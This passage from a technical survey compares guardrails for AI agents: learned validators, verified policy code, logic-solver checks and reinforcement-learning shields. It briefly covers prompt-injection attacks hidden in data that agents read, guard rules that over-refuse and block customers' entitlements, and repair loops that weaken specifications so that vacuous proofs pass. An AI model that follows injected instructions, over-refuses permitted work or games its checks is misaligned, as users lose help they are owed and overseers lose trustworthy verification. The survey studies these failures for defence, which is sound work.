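The exceptions, the alternatives and the choice of tasks may each explain part of the difference from MetaAct. Every test task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, and a general warning helps with many such traps. But more than a quarter of the runs still went wrong. Dai and Wang also name excessive refusal as the main weakness of their rules, which they could not have measured by replay because the rules are text.

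*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied customer-service agents for a simulated airline. The prompt contained the airline's policy, but the booking tools carried out any well-formed command, including forbidden cancellations. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message. Four short, hand-written validators raised its task success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model from 2025, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this experiment was not repeated.

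Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have helped as much as the validators. In one task it probably could not have, because the customer lied to get a cancellation, and the validator checked the booking record instead of relying on the customer's account. The agent solved this task in all 16 attempts with the validators and in at most one of 16 without them.

### Violations that remain

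MetaAct's other experiments did not reach 0%. An ablation study on ScienceWorld removed one part of the system at a time. The complete system had a violation rate of 16.7%. Removing the unions raised the rate to 29.2%, and removing any one of the successful runs used as evidence, the repair loop or the replay test raised it to 22.9%.

Zhao and colleagues do not explain why this differs from the 0% in the main experiment, but their appendices suggest several reasons. The 0% covers only rules about what to focus on, and counts only the violations that the generated validator detects. When the researchers counted violations of all the generated rules, they found 78 in the same blocked runs, all for repeatedly looking around.

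The generated rules also have gaps. They blocked nothing that hand-written rules about focusing allowed, but they caught only 81% of the actions those rules refused. The system produced rules for just 10 of the 30 ScienceWorld task types, so it had nothing to enforce on the other 20. The ablation study probably measured violations against a fuller set of rules, in which case both gaps would contribute to its 16.7% violation figure.

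The 13% comes from a run in which the agent, using GPT-4.1-mini, started without any rules and learned them over 100 consecutive WebShop episodes. It violated constraints in 13 episodes, compared with 31 for an agent that learned nothing and 35 for one that wrote its lessons as text. Its average score rose from 48 in the first 20 episodes to 64 in the last 20. Some violations are unavoidable in this setting, because the system needs recorded failures before it can write a rule. That may be acceptable in a web shop, but a building cannot lose emergency power several times before its battery controller has a rule for keeping charge in reserve.

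### What replay catches and what it misses

Replay works well for finding rules that are too broad, provided that the log contains successes. The WebShop rule that blocked 61.4% of successful runs could have looked excellent if it had been tested only on failures, since even a rule that blocks everything has a coverage of 1.

On ScienceWorld runs that the system had not used to test the rules, harmful blocking (the blocking of correct actions) was 6.5% for accepted rules and 23.1% for rejected ones. Catastrophic blocking was 0.2% for accepted rules and 10.0% for rejected ones. The measure eff predicted harm best. The benefit was smaller in a separate analysis of one fixed pool of rules, where harmful blocking was 18.8% with the test and 26.1% without it. The test was also fairly robust to bad data. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 30% of the runs, it accepted far fewer rules,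 and the harm from those it accepted rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%.

The airline study also used recorded behaviour to check human-written rules. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as false if the reference solution made the call that had been blocked. The cancellation validator was right in all 161 cases, but the baggage validator was right in only 2 of 42, so it mostly stopped agents from doing what the customer was entitled to. Overall success still improved, so the bad validator could have gone unnoticed without this audit.

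A correct rule can fail the test because it never fires. Of the rules that MetaAct rejected, 71% had blocked nothing in the failed runs. The language model had often described the failure sensibly but filled in a template that did not match the logged actions. Lowering the required coverage to zero produced no rules for additional task types, and it is not clear that more failed runs would have helped.

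MetaAct cannot address failures outside its six rule kinds. None of them compares two numbers, so it could not express the battery's reserve rule unless an engineer added a kind for numerical limits. But adding kinds does not guarantee better coverage. Zhao and colleagues began with five and added revisit_block after noticing that seven of ten rejected rules were about agents leaving the right place. The new kind fixed some individual failures, but the number of task types with an accepted rule stayed about the same.

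Replay can also test rules only against actions in the log. If no recorded day includes charging at 17:00, a rule that forbids it causes no false blocks in replay, even though the battery may need to charge then on some later day. The log also has no record of forbidden actions that nobody has tried. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent's logs contained too few failures to learn from, so MetaAct produced no rules.

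Repeating the whole procedure with the same evidence does not reproduce the same rules. In three attempts, only 2 of 20 task types received the same kinds of rule each time, although the resulting validators agreed on 86% of individual actions. An operator should therefore save the accepted validator instead of generating it again.

Some systems correct their rules during use instead. In *LogicGuard*, Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) have a language model read whole trajectories and propose rules in temporal logic, such as one against crafting a second wooden pickaxe. They drop a rule if it blocks the agent too often. The share of household tasks completed rose from 47% to 72%, and failed actions in Minecraft fell from 23% to 4.5%.

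### Rules fixed before deployment

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for safety rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, one rule for a household robot applies when the robot is about to pour a liquid, and stops it if the target is not on a list of things that are allowed to get wet. Other possible responses are to ask a person for approval, carry out a preset action or tell the model to reconsider.

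With hand-written rules, the robot completed none of the dangerous tasks in ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues then had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, write the rules from a tenth of the dangerous cases. On the remaining cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky program code. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. It also gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which would normally be the recall, so it is unclear what share the rules missed. In a driving simulator, where o1 had no examples, its rules prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios.

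Some generated rules were far too broad. o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely into a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Replay would expose this mistake if the log contained even one run in which the robot watered a plant. Wang and colleagues measured such errors on unseen cases but did not use them to reject or repair rules.

*OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from expert demonstrations. If one action makes up a large enough share of the five steps before another, the system treats the first as a requirement for the second. Other rules, drawn partly from a public database of common knowledge, describe what can be done with each object. A blocked agent receives an explanation and tries again, but after a fixed number of refusals the run counts as a failure.

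An ordering rule can require an action that usually comes first even when it is unnecessary. If the battery's operators had always charged it shortly before an evening sale, such a rule would require charging even when the battery was full. Liu and colleagues saw this effect in a short ScienceWorld task about animals' lifespans, where the agent scored 91.6 with the ordering rules and 98.5 without them. In a test on 200 valid and 200 invalid actions, OntoGuard refused 31 of the valid ones and allowed about 3 of the invalid ones.

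Zhao and colleagues tested both systems against MetaAct, with DeepSeek-V4-flash as the agent's model. "No guard" in the table refers to a simple agent that acts without written reasoning.

| System | ALFWorld, success | ScienceWorld, score | TextCraft, score | WebShop, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 79.9% | 44.3 | 80.6 | 57.6 |
| AgentSpec | 33.6% | 37.4 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| OntoGuard | 29.9% | 34.1 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
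| MetaAct | 95.5% | 62.1 | 97.5 | 62.1 |

The MetaAct paper concludes that rules learned from an agent's own experience and tested by replay work better than rules fixed in advance. The table is weak evidence for this. MetaAct had no rules in ALFWorld, so its lead of more than 60 percentage points there must have other causes, such as the rest of the agent or harm done by the other two guards. In ScienceWorld, MetaAct's agent scored 44.45 without any added rules, which is already higher than either competitor's score. Its score of 62.1 with rules also seems to come from the best of three runs, since the complete system averages 50.8 in the ablation study.

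AgentSpec is designed to prevent hazards, while these benchmarks reward finished tasks. Stopping an agent makes sense when it is about to pour water on a laptop, but in a game it forfeits the remaining points. A WebShop score of exactly zero suggests that the guard kept the agent from ever completing a purchase. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the agent used 5,400 tokens per episode with AgentSpec and 31,900 without a guard, so the guarded runs probably ended early. AgentSpec can also leave doubtful cases to a person. In its own tests, reviewers approved all 24 programs that one rule had flagged for loading stored data unsafely. In a benchmark without a reviewer, such flags become false rejects.

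OntoGuard's score of 34.1 in ScienceWorld is far below the 89.56 in its own paper. For that paper, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 and the full training set of demonstrations, and they reported the best of three runs. When a fatal mistake made the score negative, they kept the last score before the mistake, so their results leave out much of the damage that the thermometer rule is meant to prevent. Without its rules, their agent still averaged 78.7 over the 30 task types, so the rules added about 11 points. MetaAct's rules added a similar amount, 10 points, to a much weaker agent.

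## Generated rules checked by a logic solver

Replay tests a rule only on logged actions. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers and other data can all be true at once, can also search actions that nobody has tried. The engineer describes the environment in formulas, adds the generated rule and asks the solver for a run that obeys the rule but breaks the specification, a precise statement of what the rule must achieve. If such a run exists, the solver can return it as a counterexample, which the language model uses to repair the rule.

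### Searching for a run that breaks the specification

Let I(s) mean that a run can start in state s, V(s, a) that the rule allows action a in s, T(s, a, s′) that this action leads to s′, and B(s) that s breaks the specification. For runs of k steps, the solver receives the formula

I(s₀) ∧ [V(s₀, a₀) ∧ T(s₀, a₀, s₁)] ∧ … ∧ [V(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, sₖ)] ∧ [B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)],

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The lecture slides TU Graz's *SAT-Based Model Checking* (2024) state the theorem behind this method, which is called bounded model checking: a formula of this kind has a solution exactly when a counterexample of at most k steps exists. The search usually starts at k = 0 and adds one step at a time.

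Take the rule "never discharge at 17:00" again, and suppose the battery is full at noon. Up to k = 5, no run reaches 18:00, so the solver finds no violation. At k = 6 it can return this one:

| Time | 12:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 | 16:00 | 17:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored (kWh) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Action | hold | hold | hold | discharge 4 | discharge 4 | hold | |

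The language model uses the counterexample to write a new rule, which at 17:00 allows only actions that leave at least 6 kWh. The solver now finds no violation at k = 6, but the new rule still allows the first five steps in the table. These steps leave the battery with 2 kWh at 17:00, when the rule allows no action. The formula has no way to continue this run to 18:00, so the run no longer counts as a violation, although the real battery will reach 18:00 without its reserve.

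To find this error, the engineer also has to check whether an allowed run can reach a state in which the rule blocks every action. *Soteria* (2026), a system that verifies a language model's plans before an agent carries them out, includes this check. It proves that a plan cannot get stuck at any intermediate state, that every tool call meets its preconditions, and that every possible run complies with the policy.

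A counterexample can also reveal a mistake in the description of the environment. OCamlPro's *Unrolling and BMC*, a tutorial for the solver Z3, checks whether a stopwatch can ever show a negative number. Z3 returns a stopwatch that starts at −1, because the description didn't specify a starting value. After the tutorial adds the missing condition, Z3 finds no violation. A language model given only the counterexample might have changed a correct rule.

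### What a finite horizon leaves unproved

A search to k = 6 from noon covers only the first evening, so the solver could not find a violation on the second evening, which would take 30 steps to reach. If the battery's state consists of the hour and one of six energy levels (0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 kWh), there are 144 possible states. A shortest run to any of them never visits the same state twice, so a search to 143 steps covers every state the battery can reach. TU Graz calls such a limit a completeness threshold and notes that it is typically very large. If the battery can charge any fraction of a kilowatt-hour, the number of states is infinite and this argument gives no limit.

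Induction avoids the long search. The engineer has the solver check 24 steps from midnight, starting with any amount between 0 and 10 kWh. If no allowed run breaks the reserve rule or leaves that range, the result also covers every later day, because each starts within the same range. *Tether* (2026) uses induction for policies that control language-model agents. A language model writes a proof for the Lean proof checker, showing that the policy preserves properties such as keeping secret data out of the agent's context, however long the run.

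Longer runs can also make a requirement harder to meet. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a language model writes lists of 17 to 46 rules that control an agent, and a verifier's feedback helps repair them. The lists passed verification on about 90% of new grid-world problems, but neither they nor any learned controller passed on Pac-Man games beyond a length of 20.

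### A tree that switches between masks

Potteiger and colleagues use Z3 to check rules that determine which action mask applies. Their agents carry out tasks with several parts, such as LockedRoom, a grid world where the agent has to open the door to one room, pick up a key there, unlock another door and reach a goal. ChatGPT-5 divides the task into subtasks and writes two logical formulas and two masks for each. One formula is true when the subtask is complete, and the other is true when the agent is close to the object it needs.

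A fixed template arranges these pieces into a behaviour tree, a branching list of checks that the program runs from the top after every step. In paraphrase:

```
for each subtask, in order:
    complete?            go on to the next subtask
    not near the object? use mask 1 (navigation)
    otherwise            use mask 2 (interaction)
```

The environment has seven actions. For the first door, mask 1 allows the agent to turn left, turn right or move forward, and mask 2 allows it to turn left, turn right or toggle the door. The tree also gives the agent a bonus when a formula becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false again. If the agent drops the key, the next pass through the tree returns to the subtask of picking it up and restores that subtask's masks. Potteiger and colleagues call the structure a masking reward behaviour tree.

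The solver checks the formulas against five specifications. In the table, g means the whole task is complete, ψ means the subtask is complete, and φ means the agent is near the object. A subscript gives the time step, and H is the number of states in the run.

| Specification | Condition |
|---|---|
| Completion | In every run, if g holds at the end, ψ held at some step |
| Completion is not trivial | N different runs exist in which ψ never holds |
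| Proximity | In every run, if ψₜ is false and ψₜ₊₁ is true, φₜ is true |
| Proximity is not trivial | N different runs exist in which φ never holds |
| Persistence | N different runs exist in which, if g holds at the end, every ψ stays true once it is true |

The two non-triviality conditions rule out formulas such as "true", which would pass the completion check without describing anything. As written, the persistence condition has a similar gap, since any run that leaves the task unfinished satisfies it. But Z3 rejected a formula under this condition, so the program presumably requires the runs to finish the task.

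The rejected formula was "the door is open". In the solver's model, an object hidden from view has the state −1, and an agent standing in a doorway hides the door. The formula therefore became false as the agent walked through. Every successful run has to pass through that doorway to fetch the key, so no run satisfied persistence. The solver had looked for suitable runs and found none, so it had no single counterexample to return. The program instead gave ChatGPT-5 the subtask's name and a description of the failure, and ChatGPT-5 changed the formula to "the door is open or its state is −1".

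Without this repair, the agent would have received a penalty for walking through the door and might have got stuck. The final proximity formula counts an agent in the doorway as near the door, so with the old completion formula the tree would have selected mask 2, which allows turning and toggling but not moving forward.

Z3 found another error in a task where a robot arm moves a block to one of two targets. It returned a run in which the block reached the target before the proximity formula became true. ChatGPT-5 fixed the error by increasing the distances that count as near.

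### What the solver checked

None of the five specifications mentions a mask, so the solver checks the formulas that switch between masks but not the lists of allowed actions. If ChatGPT-5 had left "toggle" out of mask 2, all five checks would still have passed, but the agent could never have opened the door. The solver could detect this error if the engineer restricted each step to the actions in the current mask and checked whether any run still completes the task. The masks in this study are meant to speed up learning, and none enforces a safety rule.

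Z3 examined runs with a horizon of 25 steps, while training episodes could last 100 to 500 steps, depending on the task. This difference matters most for the completion condition, which covers a run from its start. It matters less for proximity, which compares two consecutive steps, provided that the solver can start from any state that occurs in training. The slowest check took just under eight minutes. The program would have counted any check that exceeded 15 minutes as passed. That is reasonable for rules that only guide training, but a rule that protects equipment should fail the check if the solver runs out of time.

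The solver's model of the grid worlds matches the simulator's rules, so a proof about the model also holds in the simulator within the horizon. The robot arm's model is a simplification, so the solver may return a counterexample that could never happen in the simulator, or miss a failure that depends on a detail the model omits. When no model exists, Potteiger and colleagues suggest testing the formulas on ten expert demonstrations, but they warn that one expert's habits can skew the results. If the expert always drops the key after unlocking the door, every demonstration violates persistence, even though an agent could keep the key until it reaches the goal.

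### Training with the generated masks

The researchers compared four versions of the reward on five families of tasks, three in grid worlds and two with the robot arm. They trained each version with four random seeds, both with predictable dynamics and with a 5% chance of accidents such as dropping the key. One version rewarded only the completed task, and its agents almost never succeeded. Another gave a single reward for each completed subtask. The other two used the full tree, one with its masks and one without.

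The masks helped most in LockedRoom, the hardest family, which has four subtasks and 36 variants. Agents with masks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, compared with at most 70% for agents without them. In the two-target robot task, agents without masks sometimes did better, although the results of the four training runs overlapped. Potteiger and colleagues attribute the difference to masks that keep the agent from finding a better solution, which is a general drawback of strict masks.

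They also transferred agents from one grid world to AirSim, a realistic drone simulator, and ran 100 episodes with each.

| Reward used in training | Success, predictable | Success, with accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Completed task only | 0% | 0% |
| One reward per subtask | 5% | 57% |
| Tree without masks | 94% | 45% |
| Tree with masks | 97% | 94% |

The masks made little difference in the predictable version but a large one when accidents could happen. However, the agent with one reward per subtask did far better in the harder version than in the easier one, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the individual training run. The test also covered only navigation. AirSim has no way to pick up objects or open doors, so the grid world still handled those actions.

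### VeriGuard: code with conditions it must meet

For a language-model agent that sends emails or queries databases, nobody has a complete model of the environment. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, verify the validator's code instead. The user describes a safety rule in ordinary language. One language-model component writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, and another writes conditions that the function must meet. For the battery, these could be:

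```
allowed(hour, stored, change)
    requires: 0 <= stored <= 10
    ensures:  if hour is 17 and the answer is yes,
              then stored + change >= 6
```

The "requires" line is a precondition, which the verifier may assume, and the "ensures" lines are a postcondition, which it must prove. Logicians write this as {precondition} program {postcondition}. The verifier, Nagini, examines every path through the function for all possible inputs. The battery's validator returns yes at 17:00 only after checking that `after` is not below 6, so the postcondition holds. Because the function makes one decision at a time, the proof needs no horizon, but it also doesn't rule out dead ends.

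A function that always returns no also satisfies this postcondition. VeriGuard therefore prompts for conditions that cover both allowed and denied cases. The battery example would need another line requiring a yes whenever the new level is between 0 and 10 kWh and, at 17:00, also at least 6 kWh, which would make the conditions about as long as the function.

Before the proof, VeriGuard looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, a language model chooses the most plausible reading. The system then generates ordinary software tests and repairs the function until it passes them. If Nagini rejects the function, VeriGuard returns the error message to the language model, which can revise either the code or the conditions. This repeats until the proof succeeds or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

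During operation, VeriGuard intercepts each action and runs the function. A language model reads the agent's messages and fills in the function's arguments, and the proof does not cover this step. Suppose the battery holds 6 kWh at 17:00 and the agent orders "discharge 4". If the model fills in 4 instead of −4, the function calculates a new level of 10 kWh and approves the action, but the battery drops to 2 kWh.

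### VeriGuard's results

Agent Security Bench tests agents in ten scenarios against four kinds of attack, including malicious instructions hidden in data that the agent reads. Miculicich and colleagues compared VeriGuard to a guardrail language model that judges each action directly. Both reduced the attack success rate to 0% with all four models, but they differed in how many of its own tasks the agent still completed. The table gives averages over the four kinds of attack, recalculated from the paper's figures for each kind because three of its printed averages don't match those figures.

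| Agent's model | Attacks that succeed without a defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.4% | 85.1% |

Much of VeriGuard's advantage may come from what it does after a refusal. The researchers tested several responses to the same violations, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

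| Response | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the forbidden tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain, and stop the forbidden call | 0% | 63.3% |

The main comparison used the last of these. When VeriGuard only stopped the forbidden call, its agent completed 44.6% of tasks, slightly fewer than the agent with the guardrail. Miculicich and colleagues do not report whether the guardrail also explained its refusals, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of verified code from the benefit of a helpful message.

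The benchmark also provides little evidence of the proof's value. In an ablation study with Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated code alone reduced the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. The rate had already reached 0% before the researchers added formal verification, so verification could not lower it further.

Two other benchmarks test access rules. On EICU-AC, which restricts who may see which patient data, VeriGuard made no errors with any of three models. On Mind2Web-SC, which forbids certain users from certain actions on websites, its accuracy was between 95.1% and 97.2%, compared with 98.4% for AGrail, which uses a language model as the judge. With GPT-4o, VeriGuard blocked 99% of the forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted. If the functions had passed verification, these errors came from parts that the proof does not cover, such as the arguments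 or the conditions.

### A proof against the wrong specification

A language model could misread "at least 6 kWh at 18:00" as a rule about the action chosen at 18:00. If it writes `hour is 18` in both the function and the conditions, Nagini will prove that the function satisfies the conditions. The verified validator will then allow the battery to sell its reserve at 17:00. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on users confirming that the generated conditions match what they meant.

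Writing the code and its conditions separately helps only if they do not share a mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications written by a language model that is given faulty code. Such a specification can reproduce the fault or be too weak to expose it, and in both cases the faulty code passes. VeriGuard's conditions could reproduce a fault in this way because the component that revises them receives the previous version of the code. The repair loop could also weaken a condition instead of correcting the function, since that can be an easier way to complete a proof.

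Experiments with ordinary programs show that a program can pass verification when its specification requires little or nothing of it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. The example in the prompt had none, so most of the proofs covered only basic properties, such as termination. Similarly, *Spec-Harness* found that 25.7% of the generated specifications that passed verification placed no requirement on the program's behaviour.

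Vempaty and colleagues added a quick check that at least one postcondition refers to a separately written specification. This catches missing requirements but not wrong ones. In their system, where every verified program passes the check, 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Tests with known answers are therefore useful even after a proof. For the battery, an engineer could write a few correct decisions by hand, such as refusing "discharge 4" at 17:00 with 8 kWh stored, and check that the verified function gives the same answers. That test would expose the misreading of 18:00.

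People can also review the translation from words to logic. *NOMOS* (2026) describes FORGE, a system in which a language model translates a policy document into logical rules. The developers then review the rules by hand and check that they cover the original clauses.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this review. One language model translates the specification back into English, and another compares the translation with the original request. The first model does not see the request, because a model that has seen it tends to read the intended meaning into the specification. For the misread battery rule, the translation would require 6 kWh to remain after the action at 18:00, and the second model could detect that the request concerns the level at 18:00 itself.

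The researchers tested this on textbook programs in Dafny, including 182 that Dafny had verified but whose specifications did not match their descriptions. The method detected 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the faithful specifications. A single model given both texts and the same advice about what to look for scored 92.3% and 85.6%. The method's advantage shrank when stronger models acted as the judge, and it nearly disappeared with the strongest.

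## Rules that look ahead and remember: shields

At 16:00 the example battery holds 4 kWh, and power is expensive. Discharging 4 kWh is within the battery's capacity and leaves it empty at 17:00, an hour before the reserve rule applies, so a validator that checks only the next state accepts the order. But the battery can charge only 2 kWh in the last hour, so it will hold at most 2 kWh at 18:00, less than the reserve rule requires. The empty battery at 17:00 is a dead end, a state that breaks no rule yet but from which every course of action leads to a violation.

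An engineer can find the dead ends by working backwards from 18:00, when the battery needs 6 kWh. It gains at most 2 kWh an hour, so it needs at least 4 kWh at 17:00, 2 kWh at 16:00 and 0 kWh at 15:00. Any charge level meets the 15:00 requirement, so the rule doesn't restrict actions before 15:00. At 16:00 with 4 kWh, two of the four actions avoid the dead ends.

| Action at 16:00 | Stored at 17:00 | At least 4 kWh |
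|---|---|---|
| Charge 2 | 6 | yes |
| Hold | 4 | yes |
| Discharge 2 | 2 | no |
| Discharge 4 | 0 | no |

The corrected validator is hardly longer than the old one:

```
allowed(hour, stored, change):
    after = stored + change
    least = 2 if hour is 15, 4 if hour is 16,
            6 if hour is 17, otherwise 0
    return yes if least <= after <= 10, otherwise no
```

A rule of this kind is called a shield. A program computes it from a model of the environment so that the agent also stays out of dead ends.

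### A game against the environment

So far, the battery has done exactly what the agent orders. Now suppose the building may draw up to 1 kWh from it in any hour. An hour of charging then guarantees a gain of only 1 kWh, so the minimum levels rise to 5 kWh at 17:00, 4 kWh at 16:00 and so on back to 0 kWh at noon. Holding at 16:00 with 4 kWh is no longer safe, because the building could take the battery down to 3 kWh.

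Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat this problem as a game. The agent picks an action and the environment picks one of its possible outcomes. The agent wins if the run never enters a state that breaks a rule. Let F be the set of states that break no rule, and T(s, a) the set of states that can follow action a in state s. The calculation starts with W₀ = F and repeats

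Wᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wᵢ : some action a has T(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ }.

Each round removes the states in which every action could lead out of the current set. If there are finitely many states, the rounds eventually stop removing any. The remaining set, W, is the winning region. The shield allows action a in state s exactly when T(s, a) lies inside W.

The shield can act before the agent chooses, as a mask, or afterwards, as a validator that replaces unsafe actions. For rules about sequences of events, Alshiekh and colleagues translate a formula in temporal logic into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how far a run has progressed towards breaking the rule. The game's state then includes the automaton's state.

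*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the main theorem as two properties. The shield makes every policy safe, and it never changes a policy that was already safe. The first property holds because the run starts in W, every allowed action keeps it there, and every state in W has at least one allowed action. The second holds because an action that can lead out of W gives the environment a way to force a violation, so no safe policy takes it. An agent that trains under the shield can therefore still learn the best safe policy.

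The theorem assumes that the run starts in W, that T includes everything the environment can do, and that the shield receives the true state. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the agent if the environment does something outside the model, because the shield only has to work where the model is correct. A language model can write T and the rules, and ordinary code can then compute W. But if the language model mistakenly writes that the battery charges 3 kWh an hour, the code will treat 3 kWh at 17:00 as safe.

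*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) reports that the computation needed to build and solve the game is proportional to its number of states. That number grows from 144 for one battery with six energy levels to about 1.5 billion for ten such batteries together.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A classical shield becomes very strict when equipment can fail. Suppose the battery's charger has an independent 10% chance of failing each hour, and the stored energy doesn't change when it fails. The charger could fail all day, so the winning region shrinks to levels of at least 6 kWh at every hour. The agent may trade only the top 4 kWh, even at midnight with 18 hours left to recharge.

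Probabilistic shields compare risks instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. At 16:00 with 4 kWh, charging misses the evening's reserve only if the charger fails twice, so its risk is 0.01. Holding leaves one attempt and has a risk of 0.10. With δ = 0.05, the agent has to charge.

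At 17:00 with 4 kWh, even charging has a risk of 0.10, so no action passes. Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, then allows the least risky action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows actions whose risk is within a fixed margin of the lowest.

The earlier rule in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action's risk with the lowest risk available. It allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than that minimum, so δ = 0.5 permits up to twice the minimum. If some action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that carries any risk.

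TempestPy supplies its shields to standard training software as action masks. In a grid world with lava and slippery tiles, agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 fell into the lava only a few times, while agents without a shield kept falling in throughout training. TempestPy has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small problems.

### Why limits on single steps do not limit the total

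Heck and colleagues give an example with three steps, each of which can carry a 10% risk of failure. The agent can avoid this risk in the first two steps but not in the third. Suppose the operator tolerates a total risk of 20% and sets δ to 0.2. An agent that takes the first risk and is then as careful as possible fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield allows the first risk. The same calculation in the second step gives 0.19, so the shield allows that risk too. An agent that takes both risks fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

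The first figure assumes that the agent acts carefully afterwards, which the shield does not enforce, and the second leaves out the risk the agent has already taken. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its threshold ignores past risk.

A shield can keep a running account of risk, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then have both properties of the classical theorem. In a slightly adapted version of their example, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the tolerated risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent chooses the fatal action in room 1, the shield cannot tell from the run so far what the agent would have done in room 2. If the shield allows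 the fatal action in both rooms, it fails to stop the policy that takes it in both. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore keep the safety guarantee and allow as many actions as they can within it. They start with a shield that allows only the lowest-risk actions, then go through a log of past choices and try adding each one. After each addition, the program calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach under the shield and discards the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, since early additions can use up the allowed risk.

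The table compares three shields on agents that pursue reward and disregard safety. The per-step shield limits how much an action may add to the lowest achievable risk. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Task and tolerated risk | No shield | Classical | Per-step | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, about 100% | 5.0%, 84.8% |
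| Delivery drone, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, about 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Delivery drone, larger model, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

The per-step shield did well on the larger drone task, but on the other two it blocked almost nothing and its agents exceeded the limit. The shield built from a log kept its agents within the limit each time, though they used all the risk it allowed. Like a cost budget, a limit on total risk does not distinguish bad luck from a deliberate breach.

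The system can also add permissions during operation, as long as it waits until the end of each episode. If it updated the shield during an episode, it could permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent had entered, and over many episodes it could permit that action in both rooms.

### Shields built from sampled transitions

All these calculations need the true probabilities. An engineer who has watched the charger fail in 10 of 100 attempts has only an estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. At 16:00 with 4 kWh, the estimated risk of charging is 0.010, but at the upper end of the interval it is 0.031. If the operator tolerates a risk of 0.02, a shield based on the estimate accepts this situation even though the true risk may be above the limit.

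In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues build shields that hold for every probability in such intervals. They extend a method from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which gives the agent a budget y for the risk it may still take. With each action, the agent also sets a budget for each possible next state. Each of these budgets must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and their average over the next states must not exceed y.

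Suppose the charger is known to fail 10% of the time, and at 16:00 the battery is at 4 kWh with a budget of 0.05. If it charges, the state after a failure needs a budget of at least 0.10. This uses 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the current budget and leaves 0.04 for the state after a success. Holding would need a budget of 0.10, so the shield rules it out.

The robust version uses the worst probabilities in the intervals. If the agent chooses its action a and its division of the budget v at random, the condition is

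E( max Σ μ(s′) v(s′) ) ≤ y,

where the average is over the agent's choices and the maximum is over all distributions μ that the samples have not ruled out for a. The theorem states that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the total risk within the initial budget, both during training and afterwards. The samples determine how confident the engineer can be in that condition, and the experiments used an overall confidence of 95%.

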